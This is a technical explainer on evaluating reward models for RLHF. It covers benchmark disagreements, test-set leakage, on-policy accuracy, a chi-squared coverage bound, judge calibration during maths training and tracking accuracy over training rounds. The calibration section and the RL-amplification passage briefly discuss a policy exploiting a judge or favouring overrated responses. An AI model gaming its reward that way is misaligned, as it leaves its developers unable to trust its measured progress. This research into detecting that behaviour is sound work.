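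RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) focuses on length and formatting, using 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong responses, so their style gives little indication of which is right. In one example, a wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer wrong version 4.66.

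Code and maths responses were checked with unit tests and known answers. For chat, people confirmed that the correct responses were accurate and that the wrong ones contained an error. GPT-4o then rewrote each response as a short answer, a detailed plain answer and a detailed answer with formatting such as headings and lists. This rewriting could introduce label errors, since the short answer may leave out the mistake that made a response wrong.

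Comparing three correct versions with three wrong ones gives nine pairs per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairs with matching styles. "Easy" accuracy covers pairs where the correct response is more detailed or more formatted, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong response is. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.1% at the benchmark's release but only 46.6% on the hard pairs, so it must have averaged about 82% on the normal and easy pairs. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on how often the better response also looks more polished.

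RMB is larger and covers more everyday uses. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that it has 25,845 items in 49 scenarios. The prompts come from the public part of the chatbot collection that Malik and colleagues used, and model judges supplied the preferences. Using model judges makes broad coverage practical, but it may favour reward models trained on similar judges' labels.

### One reward model on several benchmarks

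Cohere reports that Command A's reward model scores 92.7% on RewardBench and an average of 72.3% on RMB. Each score measures accuracy only on that benchmark, since the two differ in their prompts and labels, and RMB includes items with more than two candidates. Models can also rank differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scores 86.7% on RewardBench, six points below Command A's reward model, but 73.8% on RMB, slightly above it.

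The table shows similar reversals. The last row comes from Wang, He and colleagues and the others from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
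| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | – | 76.7 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.8 |

The first three models are within a point of one another on RewardBench but up to 18 points apart on RM-Bench. Nemotron and QRM tie on RewardBench 2, yet QRM is close to chance on PPE and 11.5 points behind Nemotron on RMB. A problem in running QRM could explain part of that gap, so it is worth repeating the test before concluding that QRM works on only one benchmark.

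Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement between benchmarks among 17 reward models they had trained themselves. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on PPE's votes and 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench. But three of the 17 models were made deliberately bad by training on flipped preferences, and scored as low as 6% on RewardBench 2. Without those three, the correlations in the published scores fall to about 0.46 and 0.78. Benchmarks are therefore more consistent in identifying broken reward models than in ranking decent ones.

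### Leakage and selection

A benchmark score is inflated if the reward model trained on the test items. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that version 0.2 of the Skywork preference dataset dropped 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the total, that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Training on a shared prompt can teach the model what a good answer to that prompt contains, even when the responses differ and the benchmark label isn't revealed.

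One leak can affect several benchmarks. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, and the correctness part of PPE comes from public tests that developers often use for other purposes. RewardBench 2 had mostly unseen prompts when it came out, but anyone can now train on them. Checking for overlap also takes more work now, since Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs from more than 40 sources.

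Some researchers openly develop their methods on part of a benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which describes a method for guiding model judges, excludes RewardBench 2's Ties domain, uses 500 of the remaining items for development and tests on the other 1,263. The split is sound, but the resulting average isn't comparable with scores on all six domains.

When a developer chooses the model with the highest benchmark score, that score can overstate the model's accuracy even without leakage. RewardBench 2 gives its 160 precise-instruction prompts as much weight as its 495 Focus prompts, which increases sampling error. For a model like the one in the first table, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.2 points if each Ties prompt is counted as right or wrong. If a developer tested 20 equally accurate models with independent errors, the highest scorer would land about 2.2 points above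 its true accuracy on average. The real effect would be smaller because models tend to fail on the same items.

This selection, repeated over months, may favour methods that suit one benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this happened with the first RewardBench, because its scores matched those on RewardBench 2 less closely for other developers' models than for their own models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% didn't consistently come with higher scores on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so those 20 high scores were not all independent successes.

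### Ageing responses

The responses in a fixed set also become outdated. PPE's votes are between models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and RewardBench 2 includes responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models make different mistakes and write in different styles, so a reward model can keep its score on the old responses while getting worse at judging new ones.

Comparisons between reward models also depend on which models wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that each reward model had a slight tendency to favour responses from its own base model or a closely related model. A set with responses from only a few models could therefore give some reward models an advantage. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using responses from 20 models.

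Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect a new set of Chatbot Arena votes at any time, with current models and without leaked items. But scores on a new set aren't directly comparable with earlier scores. If one reward model gets 64% on the old votes and a later one gets 67% on the new votes, the difference may come from the model or from the votes. To tell which, developers have to run both reward models on the same set.

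## Accuracy on the policy's own responses

On-policy accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks responses written by the current policy. These are the only responses the reward model scores during reinforcement learning, whereas a fixed benchmark contains responses from models that existed when researchers built it. On-policy accuracy is therefore the most direct check on the scores that training will use. It is expensive to measure because each new policy needs new labels. A low figure is also hard to interpret, because the reward model may be poor or the two responses in each pair may be almost equally good.

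### Sampling and labelling the pairs

A developer first fixes a set of prompts, preferably the ones the policy will train on. The current policy then writes at least two responses to each prompt, with the same length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are) as in training. A person, a checking program or a gold reward decides which response in each pair is better, and the reward model scores both. If $g$ is the gold reward, on-policy accuracy for the policy $\pi$ is

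$$\mathrm{acc}_\pi(r) = \Pr_{x,\;\,y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

Human labels cost the most and take the longest. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract with a labelling company that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Teams usually throw away more of the early batches because of quality problems. They hope to see the data improve their model by the fourth or fifth week, but by then the policy may differ from the one that wrote the first responses.

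A program that checks answers is much cheaper, but it can only label pairs with one right and one wrong response. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of its pairs qualify. This fraction is 50% when $p$ is 50% but only 18% when $p$ is 90%, so a better policy leaves fewer pairs to test the reward model on.

A gold reward scores each response separately, so scoring ten responses to a prompt gives 45 pairs, although these contain less information than 45 independent pairs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) studies the related problem of estimating a policy's average score. For a fixed number of responses, its error bound is tightest with one response per prompt. Measuring accuracy requires at least two responses per prompt, but using many prompts still helps. The main weakness of a gold reward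 is that it is itself a model, so a reward model that shares its biases will look more accurate than it would if people judged the responses.

### Renewing the pairs

The pairs are on-policy only for the checkpoint that generated them, so the developer has to sample and label new pairs after training changes the policy.

Preference data for training goes out of date in the same way. Lambert says that Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. He takes the repeated rounds of RLHF described in the reports on Llama 2 and early Claude models as a sign that fresh responses help, but adds that the need for them is not well documented.

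When renewing a test set, it helps to change only the responses. In one part of their study, Lin and colleagues isolated a change of response model by keeping UltraFeedback's validation prompts and generating new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one before and one after further preference training. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the original UltraFeedback procedure. If the prompts and the judge had changed too, a difference in accuracy could have come from any of the three.

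### One experiment with both kinds of pair

In their paper on what makes a reward model a good teacher, Razin and colleagues measured on-policy and off-policy accuracy for the same reward models on the same prompts. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction-following examples. ArmoRM served as the gold reward and supplied all the training and test preference labels. The labels were therefore correct by definition, so label noise did not limit the measured accuracy.

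The researchers trained five reward models, each for one epoch, on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts set aside for this purpose. One model learned only from UltraFeedback's responses, which other language models had written. Another learned only from response pairs that the policy had written. For the remaining three, the policy wrote the pairs for 25%, 50% or 75% of the prompts.

They then tested all five on 500 prompts from a separate part of UltraFeedback. They measured on-policy accuracy on ten responses the policy wrote to each prompt, and off-policy accuracy on the responses that came with the dataset.

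| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy, measured on UltraFeedback, was the least accurate at ranking the policy's own responses. A developer who chose a model by its UltraFeedback accuracy would therefore have picked the worst of the five for that task.

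Mixing the two sources worked well. Using on-policy pairs for half of the prompts raised the reward model's on-policy accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 7.3 for a complete switch, and lowered its off-policy accuracy by only 0.4 points. Replacing the last quarter of the UltraFeedback pairs added 0.4 points on-policy and lost 10.2 off-policy. The off-policy figures appear to be based on one pair per prompt, which gives a 95% interval of nearly four points either way, so the order of the first three models in that column may be due to chance. The 13-point difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance.

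"On-policy" here refers only to the policy before reinforcement learning, since the researchers didn't repeat the accuracy measurements on later checkpoints. The experiment mainly tested whether the spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy improves.

### Pairs that are harder to rank

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses was 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's pairs than on UltraFeedback's. Unfamiliar text may not be the cause, because even a reward model that makes errors of the same size everywhere would be less accurate on pairs of nearly equal quality.

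Suppose that the gold margins in a set of pairs follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $d$. Let the reward model's margin equal the gold margin plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. Its accuracy is then

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arctan(d/s)}{180^\circ}.$$

If $d$ equals $s$, accuracy is 75%. If the differences in quality are half as large and the errors stay the same, accuracy falls to 65%, although the reward model is no worse.

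Two samples from one policy probably differ less in quality than two responses in UltraFeedback, which come from models of varying ability. Lambert notes that UltraFeedback also pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, which widens the gap. If four responses have normally distributed quality, the average gap is 1.37 standard deviations with this pairing, compared with 1.13 for two responses picked at random.

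By the formula, a reward model's accuracy would fall from 76.2% to 58.7% if the gaps shrank to about a quarter of their size. It therefore isn't possible to tell from these two figures whether the model ranks the policy's responses less reliably than smaller gaps alone would explain.

### Comparing reward models on the same pairs

Testing two reward models on the same pairs holds the pairs' difficulty constant, as in the earlier comparison of models trained on different datasets. On the policy's pairs, the model trained with on-policy data scored 66.0%, 7.3 points higher than the one trained with UltraFeedback's responses.

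We can use the on-policy model to split the 17.5-point drop into two rough parts. It scored 66.0% on the kind of pair it was trained on, while the UltraFeedback model scored 76.2% on the kind it was trained on. This 10.2-point gap suggests that on-policy pairs were harder to learn to rank, and the other 7.3 points come from training on UltraFeedback responses instead of the policy's own. The split is rough because a larger reward model or more data might have raised accuracy on the policy's pairs well above 66%.

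Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with a different fine-tuning set and with a different gold reward. The table compares the two extreme reward models in each version.

| Policy and gold reward | UltraFeedback-trained, off-policy pairs | UltraFeedback-trained, on-policy pairs | On-policy-trained, on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, ArmoRM | 76.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
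| Pythia-1B, ArmoRM | 74.6% | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| Pythia-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 75.4% | 56.7% | 70.2% |
| Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 71.6% | 57.8% | 67.8% |

On the policy's pairs, the on-policy model led by 7 to 14 points in every version, so its advantage doesn't depend on one policy or one gold reward. The most surprising result is in the third row, where the policy had learned to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred responses. This brought its writing closer to the training data of the UltraFeedback-trained model, which still ranked only 56.7% of the policy's pairs correctly. A small model's imitation of good responses may contain errors that are rare in the originals, and a reward model trained on few such errors has had little chance to learn to penalise them.

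All these policies are small by current standards, and each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy. The size of the effect could be quite different for a large reward model trained on millions of varied pairs.

### Matching pairs by gold margin

A developer can also hold difficulty constant for a single reward model by sorting on-policy and off-policy pairs into the same bins by the size of their gold margin. Pairs in the same bin have similar differences in quality, so the developer compares accuracy on the two sets within each bin. To get one figure for each set, the developer averages its accuracies across the bins, using the same weights for both sets.

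Suppose that 20% of the off-policy pairs have small gold margins and 80% have large ones, while 70% of the on-policy pairs have small margins and 30% large ones. The reward model has these accuracies:

| Pairs | Small margins | Large margins | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| On-policy | 55% | 75% | 61% |
| On-policy, weighted like the off-policy set | 55% | 75% | 71% |

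Accuracy drops by 19 points overall. Ten of those points come from the larger share of close pairs. The other nine remain after reweighting and reflect worse ranking of the policy's responses.

This method needs gold margins that are comparable across both sets. If the gold reward compresses scores for one policy's style of writing, pairs with equal margins may differ in true quality. With human labels, developers can use the share of annotators who prefer the better response instead of the margin, but this requires several votes per pair. A program that only marks answers right or wrong gives every usable pair the same margin, so developers can instead match on how often the policy solves the problem. Razin and colleagues report no matched figures, so their experiment relies on comparing reward models on the same pairs.

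The unmatched figure of 61% is still useful because a policy that produces mostly close pairs has to learn from them, and the figure measures how often the reward model orders them correctly. But each error on a close pair does less harm. A reward model that is wrong on 40% of pairs with a gold margin of 0.1 loses an average of 0.04 per choice, while one that is wrong on 15% of pairs with a margin of 1 loses 0.15.

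### A bound on the error under the policy

A standard argument gives an upper limit on how much worse a reward model can be on the policy's responses than on its training distribution. The limit depends on how far apart the two distributions are. It applies to errors in the scores themselves, so let $e(x,y)$ be the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward.

Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of a prompt and response under the policy divided by their probability in the training distribution. A response that the policy writes 50 times as often has a weight of 50. Averaging over the policy's responses is the same as averaging over the training distribution with these weights, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

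$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

The chi-squared divergence measures how far the weights are from 1. It is defined as $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(w-1)^2]$, and because the weights average 1 over the training distribution, this equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2] - 1$. Substituting gives the coverage bound:

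$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

Suppose 1% of the training responses are of a rare type, but the policy comes to write them half the time. The weights are 50 for the rare type and about 0.5 for everything else, so $1+\chi^2$ is about 25. If the mean squared error in training is 0.0025, the bound on the policy's average error is about 0.25, five times the root-mean-square training error of 0.05.

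The policy can come very close to this limit. If the reward model is exactly right on ordinary responses and off by 0.5 on the rare type, its mean squared error in training is 0.0025 and its average error under the policy is 0.25. If it is instead off by 0.05 everywhere, its mean squared error in training is also 0.0025, but its average error under the policy stays at 0.05.

Tang and colleagues build this bound into a larger one for RLHF. The larger bound also covers the random error from using finitely many prompts and responses, and the error from clipping extreme values in the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. More evaluation prompts reduce the random error but leave the coverage term unchanged, so a policy's average score can be measured precisely and still be misleading.

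They also bound the amplification factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ by the product of two parts, one for a change of prompts and one for a change of responses. Collecting preferences on more relevant prompts reduces the prompt part, while sampling responses from a more recent policy reduces the response part. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the shift was almost entirely in the responses. The analysis doesn't cover how many labels to collect for either remedy.

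The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. Suppose a change in the policy raises $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ by a factor of 1.01 per token, independently for each token. Over 500 tokens the factor grows to 145, and the bound becomes 12 times the training error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical training error is 0.1, the bound on the average error is 1.2, even though no error can exceed 1. If the policy writes something that has zero probability in the training distribution, there is no finite bound.

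The same argument works for accuracy if we replace $e$ with a quantity that is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 otherwise. The share of wrong rankings under the policy is then at most

$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong rankings on the training distribution and $\chi^2$ now compares distributions of pairs. For an off-policy accuracy of 76.2%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.238. Even with no shift at all, the formula only guarantees an on-policy accuracy of 51%. It would be consistent with the measured 58.7%, but also with almost anything else.

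Reinforcement learning also makes the shift depend on the reward model's mistakes. If training fully maximises the usual objective with penalty constant $\lambda$, the policy's probability for a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, scoring a response 0.3 too high multiplies its relative weight by $e^3$, or about 20. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that this weighting can amplify mild errors where the learned reward is high, so a small error on the starting policy's responses doesn't ensure a good final policy. The exponential weighting also applies to language models, though their rates don't, because they analyse a simplified network with normally distributed inputs. Developers therefore have a reason to repeat on-policy tests during training,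 when the policy has started to favour responses that the reward model overrates.

### Calibration during policy training

Repeated tests are much easier when a program can label every response. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy, the 1.7-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems. At each of 100 training steps, it wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 responses per run. The researchers logged whether each answer matched an answer key, but in most runs these labels did not affect training.

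The reward came from a judge with 26 billion parameters. The judge is given a problem and a response, but not the answer key, and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores, by contrast, have meaning only relative to one another. The researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 marked responses from four other language models, then kept that adjustment fixed. For comparison, they ran the same training with a second judge, built on the same underlying model, whose probabilities came from the model's next-token predictions.

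They mainly measured calibration, which is different from accuracy. When a calibrated judge gives many responses an 80% probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. If a policy solves 70% of its problems, a judge that gives every response 70% is perfectly calibrated but can't rank any pair. Halving all of a judge's probabilities would ruin its calibration without changing its rankings.

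To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted responses into ten bins by probability, compared the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. The error was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge. These figures pool all 100 steps and don't show a trend, so the researchers also tracked the average reward minus the share of correct answers. Throughout training, this difference stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for their judge and between −0.09 and −0.13 for the comparison judge.

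A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would probably have increased this difference, since its rewards would have risen faster than correctness. There was no sign of this, even though the policy's behaviour had changed. Its average response on a separate maths test grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens during training, and by about as much when the reward came from the answer key. But a stable average can hide opposite changes, such as growing overconfidence on some problems and growing caution on others.

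The study also measures ranking in two ways. A randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time with the researchers' judge and 94.3% with the comparison judge. This differs from pairwise accuracy because the two responses usually answer different problems, so a judge can do well partly by scoring responses to easier problems higher. The second measure compares responses to the same problem, which is closer to on-policy accuracy. When exactly one of the eight responses to a problem was correct, the researchers' judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the comparison judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% by chance. In 57% of the groups, all eight responses were correct or all eight were incorrect, so they could not be ranked by correctness.

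The two judges apparently scored different responses, because each judge's figures come from the policy trained with that judge. Both runs used the same problems in the same order, but scoring one set of responses with both judges would have been a cleaner comparison.

Calibration was worse when the researchers trained another policy for 50 steps on a different set of 1,758 problems, which the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave this policy's responses an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and the calibration error rose to 0.11. The judge still ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one 89% of the time.

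The share of correct answers probably explains much of this. Of the responses used to adjust the judge, 36% were correct. If the judge's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same but only 17% of responses are correct, a response it rates at 50% has about a 27% chance of being correct. By the same reasoning, the judge's ratings should be too low on a set with many more correct answers. This held on the full training set, where the starting model solved 69% of the problems in at least half of its attempts and the average reward was slightly too low. In terms of the coverage bound, the change of prompts seems to have affected calibration more than the change in the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the judge on about a hundred marked responses to hard problems, but they haven't tested this.

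The evidence comes from one random seed, one small policy and one subject, and the judge was much larger than the policy that might have exploited it. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which also built the judge. They have not yet run the same training with an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, so the flat reward gap is weak evidence about that kind of model. To test one, someone would have to label fresh pairs at several checkpoints, because open-ended responses have no answer key.

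## Reading the four accuracies of one model together

Training, held-out, on-policy and benchmark accuracy often rank two checkpoints differently. To explain why, a developer has to work out what changed between the sets: whether the model had trained on the pairs, who labelled them, which models wrote the responses, or which prompts they answer.

### Two invented checkpoints

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a reward model on preference pairs with a flip rate of 20% and saves two checkpoints, A at the end of training and B earlier. The label errors are random, and the developer splits the pairs into training and held-out sets randomly by prompt. A panel of experts later relabels the held-out pairs, and we treat its labels as correct. For the on-policy set, the current policy generates new pairs of responses to the held-out prompts, and the same panel labels them.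 The benchmark has its own prompts, responses and labels.

| Measurement | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99% | 76% | −23 |
| Held-out accuracy, ordinary labels | 68% | 71% | +3 |
| Held-out accuracy, same pairs with clean labels | 80% | 85% | +5 |
| On-policy accuracy | 65% | 70% | +5 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 85% | 84% | −1 |

Model A's training accuracy is not a reason to prefer it. A fifth of the training labels are wrong, so A's 99% score means it agrees with at least 19 of every 20 wrong labels.

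A does much better on mislabelled pairs that it hasn't trained on. Of every 100 held-out pairs, 80 are correctly labelled and 20 are mislabelled. A's rankings match 80 of the clean labels and 68 of the ordinary ones, which is possible only if it ranks 64 of the correctly labelled pairs and 16 of the mislabelled pairs correctly. The 68 matches are those 64 plus the 4 mislabelled pairs it gets wrong. In the training set, A ranks at most one of every 20 mislabelled pairs correctly. Both sets come from the same source, so A must have memorised the wrong training labels.

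The same calculation checks whether the label errors are random. A is right on 80% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled pairs, and B is right on 85% of each. A reward model that had learned a bias from the annotators would do worse on the mislabelled pairs. Because the errors are random, measuring accuracy with the ordinary labels only shrinks B's lead, from five points to three.

B leads by five points on the policy's responses, the same margin as on the clean held-out pairs. Both checkpoints score 15 points lower on the policy's responses than on those pairs, so there is no sign that the policy's writing lowers A's accuracy more than B's.

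A's one-point lead on the benchmark may be due to chance. Even if it is real, B is the better choice for reinforcement learning because it more accurately ranks responses to the developer's prompts, which are the ones the policy has to answer. The choice could be different for best-of-N sampling, which, as Razin and colleagues note, applies the reward model to the prompts that arrive at test time. The developer should therefore sample the policy's responses to users' prompts before deciding.

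### What each gap measures

A gap between two accuracies has a clear cause only if the two sets differ in one respect.

| Change of set | A | B | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to held-out, ordinary labels | −31 | −5 | Exposure in training |
| Ordinary to clean labels, same pairs | +12 | +14 | Labels |
| Clean held-out to on-policy | −15 | −15 | Responses |
| Clean held-out to benchmark | +5 | −1 | Prompts, responses and source of labels |

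A scores 68% on held-out pairs and 85% on the benchmark. The held-out labels account for 12 points of this 17-point gap, because relabelling the same pairs raises A's accuracy to 80%. Without the clean labels, the developer might conclude that the benchmark is far too easy.

The remaining five points combine several causes, which may partly cancel out. Suppose the models that wrote the held-out responses also answer the benchmark's prompts, the panel labels these pairs, and A gets 77% of them right. Changing the prompts then lowers A's accuracy by three points from 80%, and switching to the benchmark's own responses and labels raises it by eight, to 85%. The split could differ if the developer changed the responses first, since some prompts may be hard only with certain kinds of response.

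Changing only the prompts is never quite possible, because the same model writes different responses to different prompts. Lin and colleagues came close by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. Changing only the responses is easier, and probably more useful if the developer can build only one extra set. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts.

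*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) isolates the effect of the responses in a toy experiment with a single prompt, a known reward, and responses that are points on a plane. The prompt and the labelling rule stayed fixed, but the reward model's accuracy on the policy's pairs still fell quickly as the policy moved. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy was likely to produce. Its accuracy near the current policy rose again, so the earlier drop can't have come only from the policy's pairs being closer in quality.

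The −31 in the table is a less direct measure of exposure, because the training and held-out sets contain different pairs. A random split should make the two sets about equally difficult. If the split isn't random, the developer can score the same pairs with models that did and didn't train on them, as Verhoeven and colleagues did.

Isolating the effect of labels requires keeping the pairs the same. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each pair in a sample of user conversations. They tested reward models on two sets, one with a randomly chosen label for each pair and one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Training on single labels raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on the first set and from 66.8% to 71.0% on the second.

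The researchers conclude that single labels are too noisy to show reliably whether training helped. But the second set also leaves out every pair that annotators disagreed on, and those pairs are probably harder. Scoring the models on all the pairs, once against a single vote and once against the majority vote, would show how much the labels alone contribute.

### Patterns and what to measure next

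Most patterns have more than one plausible cause, so the table also lists a measurement that would help to tell the causes apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy far above held-out accuracy | Memorised labels, or held-out pairs from a different source | Score the same pairs with models that did and didn't train on them |
| Ordinary held-out accuracy far below clean accuracy on the same pairs | Random errors or real disagreement in the ordinary labels | Collect several votes per pair |
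| Ordinary held-out accuracy equal to or above clean accuracy on the same pairs | A bias that the model learned from the annotators | Look for a feature that the mislabelled pairs share, such as length, and test on pairs matched for it |
| On-policy accuracy far below clean held-out accuracy | Unfamiliar responses, or smaller differences in quality | Match the two sets by gold margin |
| Benchmark accuracy far above clean held-out accuracy | Easier pairs, different prompts or leaked items | Remove overlapping prompts, then collect new responses to the rest |
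| On-policy accuracy flat from round to round | No progress, or progress that harder pairs cancel out | Score the old reward model on the newest pairs |
| On-policy accuracy falling while benchmark accuracy stays flat | Responses that have moved away from the training data, or closer pairs | Retrain on some of the new pairs and compare both models on the rest |

The third pattern is the most worrying, because random errors can't produce it if the model is better than chance. The model must be agreeing with wrong labels more often than it would if the errors were random.

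In the invented example, leaked items could explain A's benchmark lead, because A trained for longer on any pairs that overlapped with the benchmark. If so, the lead should disappear when the developer removes the overlapping items.

### Tracking accuracy over several rounds

Many developers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model on fresh preferences, so each round produces a new on-policy set. Suppose accuracy is 70% in both of the first two rounds. The second reward model may be no better than the first, or it may be better but tested on harder pairs. To find out, the developer can score both models on both sets. Comparing the models on the same set shows whether the second is better, and comparing one model's accuracy across the two sets shows whether the second set is harder.

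Nie and colleagues report such a comparison for four reward models from September to December 2024. Each model trained on all the preference data up to its date. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which annotators judged responses to existing conversations.

| Reward model | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
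| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On the December pairs, the newest model was 16.7 points more accurate than the September one. Meta would have seen little of this improvement if it had scored each model only on the newest pairs at the time, where the accuracies were 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2%. It would also have seen little improvement on the September pairs alone, where accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, but those results do show that the later models hadn't lost what the first one had learned.

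Old models did even worse on a second kind of pair, for which annotators chatted with a character and judged each reply. The September model scored 60.8% on September's pairs but only 50.0% to 51.3% on the later batches, about what guessing would give. The December model scored 66.9% on December's pairs.

Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so changes in labelling probably weren't the main reason old models did badly on new batches. But both prompts and responses changed, and some responses came from a pool of policies or from special rewriting instructions, so the batches aren't purely on-policy sets. Each model's accuracy on a batch also jumped when that batch entered its training data. Unless the test pairs and other pairs from the same conversations stayed out of training, the jump doesn't show that the model learned something general.

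A developer can build up a comparison like this by setting some pairs aside in every round. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of language models, describes holding out 1,000 examples from each batch of preference data. The developer also has to keep the weights of every old reward model to score it on later sets.

One fixed set should stay in use throughout. It can be a public benchmark or the first round's on-policy pairs, as long as the pairs and labels never change. It mainly helps detect forgetting, but it also lets us compare reward models if an old one is lost. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, fixed only the prompts. Over four rounds, they had each policy answer the same 2,000 unseen instructions and compared the learned reward with a gold reward. The gap narrowed from round to round, but by less in later rounds.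 They compared average rewards and score distributions, so their results don't show how pairwise accuracy changed or how the first reward model would have ranked the last policy's responses.

Reweighting old pairs, as in Ackermann and colleagues' toy experiment, could in principle replace new labels, but with text the weights become too extreme. In their language-model experiments, they raised the probability ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into about 1.014. This makes training stable, but the weights are then too nearly equal to be useful for estimating the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses.

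### Comparing checkpoints on the same pairs

B's leads in the invented example mean little without an estimate of their sampling error. For each pair, let $d$ be 1 if only B ranks it correctly, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average of $d$ is B's lead in accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these differences instead of from the two separate scores. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated lead.

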